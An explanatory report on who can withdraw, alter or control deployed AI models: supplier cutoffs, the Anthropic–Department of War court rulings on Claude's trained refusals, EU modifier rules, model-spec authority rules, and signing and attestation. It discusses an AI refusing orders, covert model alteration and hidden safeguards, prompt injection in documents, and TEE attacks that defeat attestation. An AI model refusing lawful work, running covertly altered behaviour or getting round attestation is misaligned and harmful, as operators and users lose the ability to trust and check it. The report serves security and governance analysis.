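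OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections on how its models and their answers are used. It has not published those protections, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. The threat to withdraw may have won OpenAI better terms, or OpenAI may have decided that carrying out the threat would do it too much harm.

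### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most developers of open-weight models share their files on Hugging Face, a website from which anyone can download them. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. Nvidia presumably expects fast growth or sees value in the site beyond the site's revenue.

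Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open across models, software frameworks, clouds and computing platforms. No one has reported that Nvidia has restricted anything on the site. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not yet complete, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date.

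The US Justice Department has begun asking about the deal. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from late October, cites two unnamed people who say officials have asked whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI". The inquiry is part of a longer investigation into Nvidia's conduct and may lead to nothing. Officials have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Specialists worried about continued access to that software too, and Nvidia made a similar promise.

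The owner of a download site such as Hugging Face could remove a model, make it harder to find or replace its files. Removal would not affect people who already had a copy, and developers could publish the files elsewhere. Replacement would be more dangerous, though users can check a file by comparing its checksum with the one the developer published. If the developer published the checksum only on that site, the owner could replace it too.

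Nvidia would gain little from such crude tampering. It makes its money from chips, so it would more plausibly be tempted to favour models and file formats that run best on its own hardware. The site could do this through search rankings and default settings, without withdrawing any models. Huang's promise to stay open across computing platforms seems to address that worry directly, but a user who thought Nvidia had broken the promise would probably have no way to enforce it.

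### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's terms of use forbid mass surveillance of civilians. No government had ordered the company to disable the services.

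Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's business records and not read the customer's data. A host that respects its customers' privacy may therefore depend on journalists or employees to learn of breaches of its terms. Seven weeks passed between the report and the withdrawal. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in that time, apparently intending to use AWS instead.

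Microsoft's refusal to provide some services to the Israeli military modestly supports the idea that leaders depend on other people's cooperation. An army that rents its computers depends on a supplier that can refuse to serve it. But a customer with a government's budget can usually find another supplier, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The refusal would matter far more if every capable supplier took the same position, or if only Microsoft could provide the service.

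| Case | Who acted | Power used | Notice | What users could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government, then Anthropic and the cloud hosts | Export-control law | None | Older Claude models or other companies' models |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic | Its choice of whom to supply | Less than five days | Their own Anthropic key, or another model |
| Cursor, August to December 2026 | OpenAI | Right to cancel after a change of owner | 76 days, then an extension; the cutoff never happened | Their own OpenAI key for some features, the Codex extension, or another model |
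| Hugging Face, from September 2026 | Nvidia, once the purchase is complete | Ownership of the download site | No withdrawal announced | Copies they already hold, or another site |
| Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Microsoft | Its terms of use | Seven weeks after the press report | Another cloud company |

### Withdrawal and covert alteration

When a supplier withdraws a model, its direct customers know something has changed, usually know who is responsible, and can start looking for a replacement. After a covert alteration, they keep relying on answers they would reject if they knew about the change. Withdrawal can still do more harm in the short run. For example, a hospital that suddenly loses a scheduling tool may be worse off than one whose tool has become slightly less accurate.

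Fable 5 underwent both a covert change and a shutdown within a few weeks. It first had a hidden safeguard against work on rival models, which Anthropic, todai reports, agreed to replace by sending those requests to Opus 4.8 with a visible notice. The government's order then shut the model down, and the version that returned in July had an announced restriction. The covert change affected far fewer requests than the shutdown, but it could have put false results into research that people would keep citing after the model came back.

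Even when companies upstream know that a model has been withdrawn, users further down the chain can be switched to another model without knowing it. AWS and GitHub told their customers that Fable 5 was no longer available. If the housing app's router had then moved to the next model on its list, the app would have kept working, and the tenant would have had no reason to suspect that a different model was advising her. The firm might not have noticed either, unless it kept the kind of record that Greenberg Traurig recommends. Automatic fallback prevents interruptions, so removing it would be a poor remedy. The app could instead show the name of the model that answered, which would take very little effort.

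News reports probably capture a larger share of cutoffs than of covert changes to prompts or weights, because cutoffs are easier to see. They are less likely to capture cases in which a supplier or government gets what it wants just by threatening a cutoff. The agreement between OpenAI and SpaceX became public because OpenAI had announced its threat in August. If OpenAI had made the same threat privately, Cursor's users might have received a product with new restrictions and never learned of the dispute.

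## Court findings and published rules on who may change a model

A lawsuit reveals details that a private threat would not, because each side must file documents and sworn statements that the other has a strong incentive to check for errors. In March 2026 Anthropic sued the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, for excluding its products. One factual question in the case was whether Anthropic could alter a copy of Claude after giving it to the military.

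### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them a looser usage policy than it gave its commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

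The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship between Anthropic and the Department of War broke down. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department.

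On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats seem hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

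Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. In early March Hegseth also issued designations under two supply-chain statutes. Congress requires challenges under one of them to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

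### Who ran Claude on the military's systems

The department's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The company would have needed access to the running model to do either.

Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. The California order describes how a model gets there:

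1. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. The department and outside cloud companies test its security and its answers to realistic prompts. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
3. The department decides whether to put the model into use.
4. The approved copy runs where Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down.
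5. If Anthropic wants the model to behave differently, it has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

Claude Gov has a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had only the department's contractual promise to follow the usage policy. If the department had broken that promise, Anthropic might never have found out. Microsoft, similarly, learned from journalists what an Israeli military unit was storing on its cloud.

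Most of this description comes from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, and a company's account of its own powers normally deserves some suspicion. But the department, which controlled the systems and had much to gain from disproving the statement, submitted no evidence against it. Nor did the department claim that its own audit of the Anthropic technology it had installed had found anything malicious. Judge Rita Lin therefore treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed, which means only that the department offered nothing to contradict the claim. This is stronger evidence than xAI's or OpenAI's account of its own failure, which no opponent had the chance to examine, but weaker than an inspection would be.

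The finding also covers only Anthropic. Once the developer hands over a model, a cloud company, a contractor or the department itself can in practice change what users receive. Neither side had much reason to investigate those parties, because nobody had accused them of anything.

A developer with no access to a running model can still determine what the model will refuse to do, because it can train limits into the model before delivery. For example, in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice or even negligence.

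### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. The statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacking. A company that openly insists on a contract term does neither.

She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because the company was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, which violated the company's right to due process. The department never explained why milder measures would not work, although it could have stopped buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers.

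The department's conduct made its fear look less genuine. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in several sensitive areas.

By then, according to Anthropic's brief, quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the department had abandoned its claim that Anthropic held a veto over deployed models. It now argued that Anthropic might secretly add limits before delivery and that the military's tests might miss them.

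This worry is much more reasonable. Military testers may do better than the auditor in the AuditBench experiments, but they cannot be sure of finding a limit that someone has tried to hide. However, the worry applies to every supplier. Lin observed that many sellers of military software could slip an unwanted function into an update, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department's only remaining argument was its distrust of Anthropic, which rested largely on the company's public criticism.

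The America First Policy Institute, whose fellow Joel Thayer filed a brief for the department in the Washington case, thinks Lin asked too little of the company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. An officer planning an operation does need to know whether the software will perform the required task. But Lin did not order the department to use Claude, and she said the department could choose another supplier.

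### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This statute uses "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "an adversary" and "otherwise subvert".

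Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". A legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026) points out that, under this reasoning, it makes no difference that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, because the manipulation takes place during training.

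The majority's best argument is that Claude's refusals are hard to predict. Anthropic trains Claude on broad principles and a character as well as giving it a list of forbidden tasks, and nobody can tell from a principle exactly which orders the model will refuse. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Such a failure would be as bad as sabotage for the people under attack, even if Claude refused from good motives.

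The majority also relied on a dispute about an overseas operation, which media reports that Anthropic put in the record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when speaking to a software supplier. Lin, considering the same episode, noted that nobody had recorded what the executive was worried about, that Anthropic had not tried to stop anything, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection. The executive's question might reasonably make a commander uneasy, but it is weak evidence that the model would have failed.

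Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's terms or risk being legally treated as a national-security threat.

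Her objection is hard to answer, because every developer trains its models to do some things and avoid others. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's request for a rehearing quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". A model trained to obey every order would also fit that definition. If so, the definition leaves out almost no developer, and only the statute's other conditions really limit the Secretary. He must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These conditions limit him only if courts examine his reasons closely, and the majority accepted his reasons here.

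| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions the statute covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Anthropic's access after delivery | None, and undisputed | Unnecessary for a risk to exist |
| Openly restricting what Claude may do | Outside the statute | Manipulation when done through training, whatever the motive |
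| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless, because notice would not have changed the decision |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The different statutes explain why the courts reached different answers about training, but not why they disagreed about motive. The department told Lin it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless" of its contractual rights, which suggests that signing the contract would not have removed the fear. That counts against the majority's account. What supports it is that the department had tolerated Anthropic's public campaign for AI regulation for years and acted only when the company refused the new terms.

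### What happens to the two rulings now

Both rulings can apply at once. Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, according to Mondaq, while the department may keep Claude out of its own contracts. A contractor that uses Claude for unrelated office work does not automatically break the rules, but it may have to show that the work is separate.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a narrower set of threats. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

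Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The latest accounts, from late November, report no decision. A reversal would change the law on what counts as manipulation, but probably not the evidence about access, which the department no longer contests.

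### Control over the next version

The two courts seem to disagree about Anthropic's power. Lin wrote that the company could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The statements are compatible if Lin meant the copy already in use and Katsas meant future copies, because Anthropic could train its next model to refuse surveillance work but cannot make a delivered one refuse.

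The department can decline the next version. Lin thought this largely answered the department's worry, because it controls when a new model goes into service and has time to test it first. The majority was less reassured. Much depends on how well the tests work, a question for experiments that neither court was in a good position to settle.

A customer that declines an update and keeps the model it has tested is safe from changes by the developer, but after two years of rapid progress that model may be far weaker than those its competitors use. The alternative is to accept a new model that it can only partly inspect. Most customers do not have this choice, because they buy answers from a service whose model the developer can replace overnight.

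### How EU law treats people who modify a system

The American cases were about whether a customer could reject a supplier. European law deals with what happens when someone further down the chain changes the product. The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", roughly the party that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Under Article 25, another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

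- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping judicial authorities to research and interpret the law. An app that advises tenants is probably not on that list, but if a company adapted it to help a rent tribunal decide cases, the company would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to manage the system's risks, document how it works and have its compliance assessed. The app's original maker would have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn the app into a high-risk system.

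None of this requires changing the weights. Rewriting the system prompt could be enough if it changed the purpose of the whole system. The duties for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the app, follow a different rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

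Take a model with 100 billion weights that its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of the number of calculations is six times the weights times the tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴

The threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. Now suppose that the bribed engineer at the host fine-tunes the model once on 10,000 misleading answers about rent, each 500 tokens long. That is 5 million tokens, so he uses:

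6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁶ = 3 × 10¹⁸

The engineer's modification is about 670,000 times too small to make the host a provider under this test. If the host neither knew nor could estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines would instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one that poses systemic risk. His modification would still be far below either threshold.

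The amount of computation used to modify a model is a sensible measure for sparing small firms paperwork over minor adjustments, but a poor guide to whether someone has changed whose interests the model serves. Training on a few thousand bad answers was enough to make GPT-4o broadly malicious. Perplexity's retraining of R1 probably also used well below a third of the original computation, and a router that rewrites answers involves no training.

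The one-third figure in the guidelines is indicative, so the Commission could depart from it in an unusual case, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Other parts of the Act might also apply to the engineer, such as its ban on some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. But Article 25 and the guidelines mainly determine who is responsible for a modified system or model. They do not require the modifier to get the developer's consent, and a party that secretly makes a small change is unlikely to take on new duties voluntarily.

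### Whose instructions a model should follow

Developers also write rules for the model itself. OpenAI's Model Spec resolves conflicts between instructions by the ranking described earlier. If the housing app's instructions forbid recommending particular solicitors and the tenant asks for a name, the app's instruction prevails. Text in an attached letter or on a web page has no authority by default, so the model should not follow a command that a landlord hides in a rent notice.

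The Model Spec ranks the authority of a message by where it arrives, and the model has no reliable way to check who wrote it. The property company that buys the app gets the app maker's authority, and so does an employee who edits the prompt without permission or a router that rewrites the app's instructions on the way to the model. The Model Spec therefore helps against a manipulative user or document, but much less against somebody who has taken over a trusted position.

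The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the document of principles on which the company trains Claude, gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say on safety questions. Individual employees do not acquire that authority by working there. If Claude has strong evidence that its weights have been stolen, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive, but it should not lie, sabotage anything or resist being shut down or retrained. The same applies if the official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct.

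The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part in a coup, which is close to Forethought's main remedy. Because Anthropic publishes the document, Claude's deference to the company's official processes is a disclosed loyalty that customers can take into account.

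These rules could fail in several ways. A thief running a stolen copy would probably not tell the model it was stolen, and an employee with enough access could train the rule away before asking for anything suspicious. A new owner could take over the official processes and issue orders through them, as the property company did at the housing app. Claude is supposed to object only if the misconduct is extreme, and slanted advice about rent might not count as extreme. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so some of it may not apply to Claude Gov.

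The D.C. Circuit majority described Claude's training on the constitution as one of the ways Anthropic restricts what the model will do. If training a model to refuse is manipulation, then so is training it to refuse to take part in a coup, and a government could cite that training as a reason to exclude the supplier. The department asked only for lawful uses, so a model that refused only illegal orders might have satisfied it. Somebody would still have to decide which orders are illegal, possibly within seconds, and the department and Anthropic would each have reasons not to leave that decision to the other.

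### From entitlement to daily practice

Court records and published rules are most useful for showing who is entitled to do what. Anthropic had no right to enter the military's systems, and the department had the right to approve each new model. The litigation also provides evidence that a rulebook cannot, because an opponent with access to the machines had a chance to refute Anthropic's account and did not.

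Court findings and published rules reveal little about daily practice. The California order describes a testing process for new models, but an outsider cannot learn from it how thoroughly the testers examined the last model or whether a contractor has edited a prompt since. xAI also had a review process for Grok's prompt, and by the company's own account someone circumvented it.

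## Signatures, attestation and shared keys

Staff can bypass a review process like xAI's, but machines can enforce part of the same rule. A server can reject a model that lacks the right signature, and a phone can withhold a question from a server running unknown software. These safeguards leave fewer people able to change a system, but each still depends on a key that somebody holds.

### Signing the weights

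The developer of the housing app's model may want every host to run exactly the files it released. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer's software calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of every file in the release.
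2. It lists the files and their hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. Whoever downloads the model recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the developer's public key.
5. They load the model only if everything matches.

If the bribed engineer at the host changes one weight out of 100 billion, the hash of that file changes completely. He can write a new manifest to match the altered file, but he can't sign it. The signature also covers the settings files and the tokenizer, so he gains nothing by changing one of those instead.

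The power to approve a change now belongs to whoever holds the private key, usually a few release engineers at the developer, and to anyone who steals it. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to keep a key file that could be stolen. The signer logs in to an ordinary account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the recipient then checks the signer's claimed identity and which company handled the login. This would eliminate long-lived credentials like those LiteLLM's attackers stole, but the login company could still let an impostor log in as the signer.

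Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing standard Nvidia uses, says Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it too. Nvidia gives Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example of a signed model. The signature proves that Nvidia published those files, but not that they match Meta's release, which users have to ask Meta to confirm.

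Nvidia's instructions tell users to fetch the public certificate from Nvidia's servers. Anyone who took over those servers and the model catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and only users who had kept an older certificate would notice. The program that checks the signature comes from PyPI, the package index through which attackers distributed the altered LiteLLM. Nvidia advises users to check the program's hash before trusting it.

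An honest host will fail this signature check if it quantizes the model, because lowering the precision changes the weight files. In a draft on the IETF website, Sharif proposes signing quantized weights as well as full-precision ones. The signature on an old release remains valid, so a host that never updated its model will pass unless the check also requires a particular version.

Signing mainly protects a host against files altered before they arrived. It does much less to protect the tenant against the host, because the host runs the check on its own machine and can skip it.

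### Public logs

A valid signature also can't reveal whether the developer signed two versions, one for everybody and another for a few people. A public log makes this harder to hide. Each time the developer signs a release, the log's operator adds an entry and calculates a new hash from that entry and the previous hash. If the operator later alters an entry, every hash from that point on changes, and anyone who saved one of them can detect the change. Real logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so a phone can confirm that one entry is among a million by checking about 20 hashes.

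Suppose a government orders the developer to sign a special version of the model for one newspaper's staff. If the reporters' devices reject releases that aren't in the public log, the developer must enter the special version's hash there. The log doesn't block the release, but anyone monitoring it could notice the entry and ask what it is.

The log's operator also keeps some power, because it could show the newspaper one log and everyone else another. Readers therefore need to compare the hashes they receive. Sigstore keeps a log of this kind, and developers can watch it for signatures that somebody else has made in their name. Such a log also partly addresses the risk that the owner of a download site could replace both a model and its checksum, since that owner would not control the log.

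### How a chip reports what it is running

Attestation applies a similar check to a running machine. The details differ between manufacturers, but the usual procedure has four steps:

1. As the machine starts, the chip measures its software, which means taking hashes of the programs it loads.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a private key that the manufacturer built into it and that no software can read.
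3. A verifier confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.
4. If they match, the user's device encrypts the request so that only the measured software can read it.

The sealed part of the machine is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The host supplies the building and the electricity, but its staff shouldn't be able to read the tenant's question, or to change the program without changing the measurements.

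Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, judge hardware attestation the most robust answer to model substitution. Statistical tests can only infer substitution from the text a host returns. With attestation, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. To verify the model, the measurements must cover the weights as well as the program that runs them, and the customer needs a published hash to compare them with.

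A customer can calculate the expected hash of an open-weight model from its public files, but only the developer knows what the hash of a closed model should be. For a closed model, attestation could still prove that all customers are getting the same model, or that the model changed overnight, but not how the developer trained it. xAI publishes its system prompts without proof that they are the ones in use, and attestation that also measured the system prompt would provide that proof.

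Slowdown is no longer a strong objection to this protection. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request it fell by 15%, but commercial hosts rarely serve one customer at a time. On newer chips, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports speeds of up to 98% of normal in the company's own tests. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a host prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly, without anyone having to trust a chip maker, but Cai and colleagues say they still take a great deal of computation for large models.

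Nvidia makes the chip, builds in the key and also runs the service that checks the evidence. Users of Google's cloud have an alternative for part of this, since DigiCert, a certificate company, offers checks that don't depend on Google's own verification.

Nvidia also explains that attestation typically happens once, when the machine starts. It records what began running, and that record stays accurate only if the approved software can't load something else later.

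Developers can also use attestation to protect their models from hosts. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key broker, a program that holds the key to a model's encrypted weights and releases it only to a machine that passes attestation. A developer could rent out a closed model on someone else's computers without letting the computers' owner copy it. But whoever runs the broker could withhold the key the next time the machine restarts. A customer such as the US Defense Department, which feared that Anthropic might disable Claude, would want to run the broker itself.

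### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has published the fullest description of attestation in a consumer AI service. An iPhone handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and they have no remote login that staff could use during an outage. The same protection covers the model files.

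Apple also tries to prevent attacks on chosen individuals. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the program that assigns requests to servers has no information about who sent them. Somebody who took over one server would therefore see a small, arbitrary share of requests and couldn't arrange to receive those of a particular politician. This is a good defence against changes aimed at a few people, which are the hardest for outside auditors to find.

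Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. So outsiders may see a version's fingerprint up to three months before they can inspect the program. They get the compiled program and only part of its source code, which slows their inspection.

*PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's first announcement of Private Cloud Compute by the security company Trail of Bits, called the design excellent but warned that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple designs the phones that check the server software, signs that software and decides what goes into the next version. It could sign a release that favoured its own products, and every phone would accept it, though the log would make the change hard to deny afterwards.

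In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia and Intel chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple keeps complete control of the software. Apple also keeps its own permanent record of the machines. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors, so breaking one vendor's security isn't enough to defeat it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says Google contributed an open-source software layer that outsiders can inspect. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

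InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if a government demands something of Google that Apple would have fought in court. If the design works, Google has no readable text to hand over, though it could still switch the machines off. A government that wanted to change the AI's answers would do better to pressure Apple, which holds the signing key.

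### Which services use attestation

Google and Meta also run private AI clouds of this kind, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, added attestation to its Model Vault service in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves its models, so that auditors can confirm the software doesn't store or leak customers' data. OpenAI began a small test of a service called Private Inference on 25 November, but *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) says the company has not set a date for general release. Phala and NEAR AI, two much smaller hosts, already make attestation their main selling point.

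| Service | Safeguard | Stage in late 2026 | Who still decides what runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's NGC catalogue | Signed models | In use since March 2025 | Nvidia signs the files, and each host chooses whether to check them |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Attestation with a public log | In use, with a newer extension to Google's cloud | Apple |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Attestation | Announced in September | Cohere |
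| OpenAI's Private Inference | Attestation | Test with a few business customers | OpenAI |
| Phala and NEAR AI | Attestation of largely open-source software | In use | The host's engineers, and the programmers whose components they use |

These companies mostly market attestation as a way to keep information secret. NVIDIA says of its part in Apple's system that "not even the system's builders" can look at users' conversations. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* is more cautious. It says the parties users must still trust include the chip's manufacturer, the operators of outside networks and the abuse-monitoring systems. Secrecy also does little for a tenant whose main worry is bad advice. Unless the measurements include the weights, a sealed machine could keep her question private but answer it with a cheaper model.

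### When the host owns the machine

Tests such as TEE.fail (October 2025), which SecurityWeek credits to researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, have shown that somebody with physical access to a server can defeat attestation on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware. This danger is fairly remote for a firm that keeps its own servers in a locked room, but it is central for the housing app, because the host, the party she wants to check, has the key to the room. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) makes the same objection, that TEEs are supposed to withstand this kind of attacker. Intel and AMD do not intend to issue fixes, according to SC Media.

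A host that defeated attestation could produce convincing evidence that it was running software it wasn't. How likely this is depends on the host. At a large cloud company, several employees would have to take part and keep quiet, and the company would be risking a very big business. At a reseller with one rack of machines, the owner could do it alone. Apple makes physical attacks harder with precautions that an ordinary host's customers don't get. It photographs the components of its own servers, seals each server with a tamper switch and invites an outside observer to monitor the checks made when the servers arrive.

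Attestation can also fail to protect users even when the chip works as designed. In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore published the results of a test in which he planted fake secrets in prompts to AI hosts and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter then disconnected three hosts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) identifies one of them as Phala, which serves models only from TEEs. The breached server had been running in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection. Phala had been getting most of its traffic from OpenRouter, at least 40 billion tokens a day, and got none from it after 11 November.

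The same month, NEAR AI reported that an attacker had run malicious code inside its protected environment by exploiting flaws in the software there. The hardware had correctly identified that software, but nobody had noticed that the flaws could be combined to break in. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version released since July. It had flagged one of the weaknesses in August but missed the steps that made the attack possible.

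Miller found only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these smaller hosts share. A separate fault in Venice, a reseller, could have let Venice or an intruder read answers that were supposedly encrypted for the user. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed it, including, Miller admits, one of his own. Openly published code and attestation records let outsiders look for faults, but hardly anyone is currently paid to do so.

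### Sharing a key among several holders

In every arrangement so far, one organisation can approve a change alone. A threshold scheme divides that power. Suppose five people each hold a key, and servers load a new model only if it carries valid signatures from any three of them. The bribed engineer, holding one key, would then need two other key-holders to sign.

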